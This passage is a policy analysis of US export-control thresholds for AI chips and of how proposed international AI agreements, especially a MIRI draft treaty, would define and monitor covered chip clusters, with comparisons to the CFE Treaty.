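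The bureau also had to decide which machines containing controlled chips it would control. One company asked it to exempt computers with only one controlled chip, but the bureau refused because exporters could have used such computers to get around the rules. However, it does not treat specialised equipment such as network routers and DNA sequencers as computers for this purpose, so its classification depends partly on what a machine is for.

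Companies that manufacture or package chips designed by others may not know what the chips are for. Under rules issued in January 2025, they must presume that an advanced processor is an upper-tier data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if a trusted designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if an eligible company packages it and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text published in February 2025 gives no higher figure for 2028, probably by mistake.

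### The H200

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 GB/s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, falls just within these limits. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, is well above both.

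Memory bandwidth thus became part of a published threshold. The definition includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a maker cannot avoid the limit by moving memory chips out of the package. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit for it.

The new policy has several conditions that do not depend on the chip's design:

- The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
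- Exports to China may not exceed half of the computing power that the maker has shipped to American customers with the same chip.
- Exports may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

The condition on American sales discourages makers from designing chips only for China. The H800 would have met both performance limits, but with no American sales, its export allowance would have been zero. With the laboratory tests, officials no longer have to rely only on the maker's data sheet.

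### The rules in late 2026

The two tiers still use the 2023 performance thresholds, and the summary of the latest rule lists no change to them. The bureau has instead changed which buyers and uses require a licence.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for upper-tier chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left some doubt about which older requirements still applied. According to Wise, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, the bureau confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at sites in other countries.

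The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on. American companies operating in these five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Following an executive order, the new rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this does not affect which chips it covers.

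The interim final rule on remote access to GPUs is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they could not import. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies from China and certain other countries with a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. That is equivalent to 758 H100s, a small cluster compared with those that train the largest models. Linked data centres that work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among buildings.

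This threshold applies to a customer's access to computing power, so it is harder to avoid by redesigning a chip. But it covers only chips that meet the published definitions, so a data centre full of H20s would apparently fall outside it, whatever its size. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts, which the bureau considers less of a security threat.

### The case for and against numerical thresholds

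A company can calculate whether a planned chip will need a licence before it spends years developing it. Companies risk large losses when they can't predict this. Nvidia faced one after it designed the H20 to meet the published limits and the government then imposed a new limit by letter.

A rule can use numbers and still be unclear. The 2022 measure depended on how many "operations" a chip could perform, but the rule did not define the word, so companies complained that they could calculate the result in several ways. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but it replaced the measure with total processing performance and explained the calculation in more detail.

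Some companies wanted more time to adjust before new rules took effect. The bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment.

Publishing a threshold also lets chipmakers design right up to it, and Nvidia repeatedly designed chips just below one. This does not always mean the threshold failed, since a limit on speed is meant to produce slower chips. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match the processing performance of one H100. The A800 is a better example of failure, because its slower connections did little to reduce its value for training. A threshold's effectiveness therefore depends largely on whether it measures what makes a chip useful. The H20 was weak for training but strong at running finished models, a strength the 2023 thresholds did not measure.

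The bureau could replace its numerical limits with a rule that controls any chip "useful for advanced AI". A maker could not design a chip to fall just below such a standard, but exporters would have to guess what officials would decide, and officials could treat similar companies differently. The notification procedure for lower-tier chips is a compromise that keeps the numerical limits but gives officials discretion over chips near them.

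Fixed thresholds also go out of date, because they cover more ordinary products as technology improves. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the 2022 rule had a separate, much lower tier for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea, starting at 8 trillion operations per second. Some phones already exceeded that. The bureau's remedies include the data-centre exemption, regular reviews and the transistor limits that rise on a set schedule.

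The Biden administration deliberately kept the threshold for the most powerful chips fixed. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the older policy of letting China buy technology a couple of generations behind the best. If the limit stayed at 4,800 while American chips improved, the gap between those chips and the ones China could buy would grow. The H200 policy partly returns to the older approach by allowing sales of a chip rated at more than three times the threshold, now that better ones are available. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended it in a bureau press release, arguing that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". Choosing between the two approaches requires deciding how large a lead the United States should try to keep, and that can't be determined from a chip's speed.

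## How proposed AI agreements would define covered chips

US export rules apply to each type of chip separately. Proposals for international limits on AI would mostly limit how much computing power someone can gather in one place, because developers train large AI models on thousands of connected chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed drafts. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would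 need approval and monitoring. The rules on chips are meant to enforce these limits. The drafters acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Owners could keep using covered chips under monitoring. The draft sets no ceiling on how many a country may have, although its governing council could limit annual production. A covered chip is therefore closer to equipment subject to the CFE Treaty, which countries had to report and show to inspectors, than to treaty-limited equipment, which was also capped in number.

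That comparison and the others with CFE definitions below are inferences from the two texts. Scher and colleagues take their precedents mainly from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also used nuclear agreements and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than what inspectors had already managed.

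### Covered clusters and H100-equivalents

The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of an Nvidia H100: 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance of 15,824. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, or with more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes (GB). Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these tests:

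- they are physically in the same place;
- the connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- their owner has networked them to work on a task together.

Governments would have to move every covered cluster into a declared, monitored facility, or start monitoring it where it is. The deadline in the draft's main text is 120 days, but an appendix gives two years as the expected time to search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

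Scher and colleagues count clusters partly because they see no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. They define an AI chip as one "designed primarily for AI computations", but hardware designed for something else may also count if someone could repurpose it. They leave the details to an annex. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is similarly loose, defining an AI chip as one that performs AI calculations efficiently.

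Unlike the US rules, the draft has no exemption for gaming cards. An internet café with 48 computers, each with an RTX 4090, would just exceed 16 H100-equivalents. If the cards counted as AI chips, the café would need monitoring.

What counts as the same place is also unclear. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. If two unrelated companies each kept ten H100s in a shared data centre, the 20 chips might count as a covered cluster, although neither company's ten would on their own.

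The two measures of speed could also conflict. A chip that is unusually fast with very short numbers could have a higher total processing performance than its 16-bit speed suggests, and the definition of an H100-equivalent does not specify which figure to use. For training, the draft does specify that the higher count applies.

The figure of 16 is a compromise, because a lower threshold would slow illegal training further but cover more harmless owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Running at half their top 8-bit speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

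### Other proposed thresholds

Most proposals set higher thresholds or none. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that only three specified a threshold for hardware speed. The three were Scher and colleagues' draft, *A Narrow Path* (a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues), and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre suggests in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* that chips in a fast-connected cluster above his threshold should need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working.

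*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a different measure, electricity use above one megawatt, for a register of data centres.

| Proposal | Threshold for monitoring, licensing or registration | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 |
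| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,000 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1 megawatt | 1,000 |

The conversions for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre assume 16-bit operations. With 8-bit operations, the same thresholds would allow only half as many H100s.

A limit on electricity avoids arguments about which chips are for AI, and it covers data centres that an owner could later fill with AI chips. But it also covers many ordinary data centres, and it permits more computing as chips become more efficient.

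*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give each "state-of-the-art" chip a unique identifier and log its transfers in a registry. At first, the registry might need reports from only six companies. The term "state-of-the-art" covers new chips without anyone having to revise a numerical threshold. But if officials took it literally, the rules would stop covering older chips as newer ones appeared, even though an owner could still combine thousands of the older chips.

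### Converting a mixed stock of chips

To convert a chip, an official would divide its total processing performance by 15,824. Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, is worth about 0.32 H100-equivalents. Suppose a research institute keeps three kinds of chip in one building, including the Ascend 910C from the Chinese company Huawei. The Ascend figures come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

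| Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 20 A100s | 6.3 | 1,600 GB |
| 10 Ascend 910Cs | 6.1 | 1,280 GB |
| 8 H20s | 1.2 | 768 GB |
| Total | 13.6 | 3,648 GB |

The institute's chips are below the limit for computing power but have nearly three times the permitted memory, so they count as a covered cluster. The institute could not lawfully avoid monitoring by spreading them over three buildings, because the draft prohibits splitting up a covered cluster to evade the rules.

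MIRI added the memory limit in 2026, and the next table shows how it changes the result for some other holdings. The GH200 combines an H100-type processor with more memory, the TPU v6e is a Google chip, and the GB200 NVL72 is an Nvidia rack with 72 chips.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Memory | Computing limit only | With memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16.0 | 1,280 GB | Not covered | Not covered |
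| 16 GH200s | 16.0 | 2,304 GB | Not covered | Covered |
| 50 A100s | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | Not covered | Covered |
| 14 H20s | 2.1 | 1,344 GB | Not covered | Covered |
| 32 TPU v6e chips | 29.7 | 1,024 GB | Covered | Covered |
| One GB200 NVL72 | 164 | 13,824 GB | Covered | Covered |

The memory limit matters most for chips such as the H20, which have a lot of memory for their speed. An owner could keep 106 H20s under the computing limit alone but only 13 under both limits.

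### Many small clusters in place of a large one

MIRI added the memory limit because of distributed training, in which developers spread a training run over many sites. In the basic version, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data and occasionally exchanges results with the others over the internet. The whole model has to fit in one site's memory, so limiting that memory limits the model's size. Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could use such sites, each at or below 16 H100-equivalents, to exceed every existing or proposed limit on training.

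According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model across multiple sites and requires five times as many sites. That makes discovery more likely, but secret training would still be possible.

The CFE Treaty had no such gap because it counted individual weapons, so 32 tanks counted as 32 however a state distributed them within the treaty area. Under the AI draft, 17 H100s in one room are a covered cluster, while 32 split between two unconnected buildings may not be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting up chips to the way criminals divide payments to keep each below the amount that banks must report.

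Governments could lower the threshold, but small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which need conspicuous cooling equipment. The draft's threshold is about 600 times smaller than that. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. CFE negotiators left out 81 mm mortars, which would have been hard for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues include small clusters and rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers to locate them.

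*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses further measures, such as asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. It notes that competent evaders might disguise their traffic, and that a lower threshold would make monitoring more intrusive.

### Can purpose override the numbers?

The State Department argued that a tank's military role took precedence over its measurements. The AI draft also has a general rule in addition to its numerical limits. Each party promises not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A government could therefore break the agreement by developing dangerous AI with fewer than 10²⁴ calculations.

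Another clause of the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. A developer could not excuse an illegal training run by saying that it only wanted to build a better translation program.

A general rule of this kind would be as useful for AI as it was for tanks, because it covers methods and designs that the drafters did not foresee. It is less useful for deciding which chips to monitor. A tank's gun and armour show much about what it is for, but an H100 looks the same whether it is training a model, running one or simulating the weather, because only the software differs.

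MIRI revised its definition to address distributed training. The original already covered chips that an owner had networked to work together, however slow their connections. MIRI added another numerical threshold because the owner of a small site could still deny that it belonged to a larger operation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more fundamental objection from a researcher named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governments could not control it without controlling distributed computing in general. His argument seems too strong while leading models still need large numbers of specialised chips, but it would become more persuasive if developers could train them on ordinary computers.

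### A list that officials can update

CFE parties could add a new tank to the list of existing types without asking their parliaments to ratify the change. The AI draft gives a technical body similar power to propose changes to definitions, training limits and the size of a covered cluster. Its director-general could make urgent changes immediately, but they would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for separating technical changes from amendments.

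The emergency power addresses one weakness of the CFE procedure, which set a deadline for starting an update but not for finishing one. The vetoes leave another weakness in place, since either country could block a lasting change. Under the earlier draft treaty, a council of 15 states could decide by majority if it did not reach consensus within 24 hours. That would prevent a single state from blocking an update, but Washington or Beijing might refuse to join an agreement that let other countries outvote it.

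A chip threshold would have to keep falling because better software makes the same chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, and below one after three years, to give the same protection. A single high-end chip would then need monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Armies could give a T-72 better ammunition and sights, but CFE negotiators did not have to plan for a threefold improvement every year.

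The draft gives examples of covered clusters but has no list of chips. A list could give each model's value in H100-equivalents, which would settle disputes over number formats. It could be fairly short, since Nvidia designs most AI chips. But it would have to be updated as new models came out, and a state that made its own chips might not report them. Photographs would help little, because a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do, as Scher and colleagues note.

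The CFE type rule, which covered every version of a listed model, would be harder to apply to chips. It would have stopped Nvidia from avoiding a limit on the A100 by selling the A800. But if the H20 counted as a version of the H100 because they use the same silicon, each H20 would count as one H100-equivalent instead of 0.15.

### Removing chips by disabling components

A state could take an MT-LB off its CFE count by replacing half the seats with ammunition racks. The AI draft has no similar procedure. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission.

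The technical body could limit what chips do inside monitored facilities. For example, it could require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. It could also restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or number formats. The chips would still be monitored, so disabling a function would limit how their owner could use them but would not remove them from the agreement.

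This caution is reasonable because many limits would be easy to reverse. A technician could replace a slow network cable in minutes, faster than soldiers could cut the ammunition racks out of an MT-LB. Software limits can also disappear by accident, as in 2021, when Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed its limit on how fast the RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency. Circuits that a manufacturer has permanently disabled would be harder to restore, but an inspector could not tell by looking at the chip whether they were disabled.

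A limit can also become less effective while it remains in place. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* warns that training methods that exchange less data undermine limits on connection speed.

Parts of the CFE certification procedure would still be useful, such as advance notice, serial numbers and a right to reinspect the equipment. Inspectors would have to test chips, since a visual check would not be enough. Engineers might also build restrictions into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes encrypted connections that could limit how many AI processors an owner can link together. If such mechanisms resisted tampering, governments might allow some chips to leave monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand covert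 attacks by a capable state.

### Exempting chips by owner or use

The AI draft does not exempt armies or intelligence agencies, even if their computers have nothing to do with AI. But it lets the technical body adapt its checks for sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might consider this unfair.

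This approach avoids the loophole that the Soviet Union claimed when it moved three army divisions to its navy, because chips that a government transferred to its defence ministry would still count. However, the transfer could weaken monitoring, so a dishonest government would have reason to put its best chips in a facility that it called sensitive.

A chip's owner is also a less reliable guide to who uses it than a tank's owner is. An army normally operates its own tanks, but a hospital can rent out its chips over the internet to a company on another continent.

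The draft would let the technical body authorise training above the normal limits for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. These exemptions would apply to a particular activity while the chips stayed under monitoring, whereas the CFE exemption for research took the tank itself off the count. An inspector could look for signs that a tank was really a test vehicle, but a chip can switch from medical research to prohibited training within seconds. Exemptions by use therefore depend on checking what the chips are doing. The draft suggests measuring their power use and rerunning some of their declared work to see whether the results match.

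The CFE Treaty also exempted equipment that was being manufactured or was awaiting export or disposal. The AI draft covers chips at all three stages, and the technical body would track them from the factory, approve each transfer and certify their destruction. The stricter rule makes sense because an owner could install chips from a warehouse within days, while a tank awaiting export would still need a trained crew and a military unit.

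The CFE test of "normal practices" might help expose false claims. If a hospital had trained small medical models for years and suddenly asked for a hundred times as much computing power, inspectors could demand an explanation. But the test would be weaker for AI than for tanks, because honest users' needs can also grow quickly.
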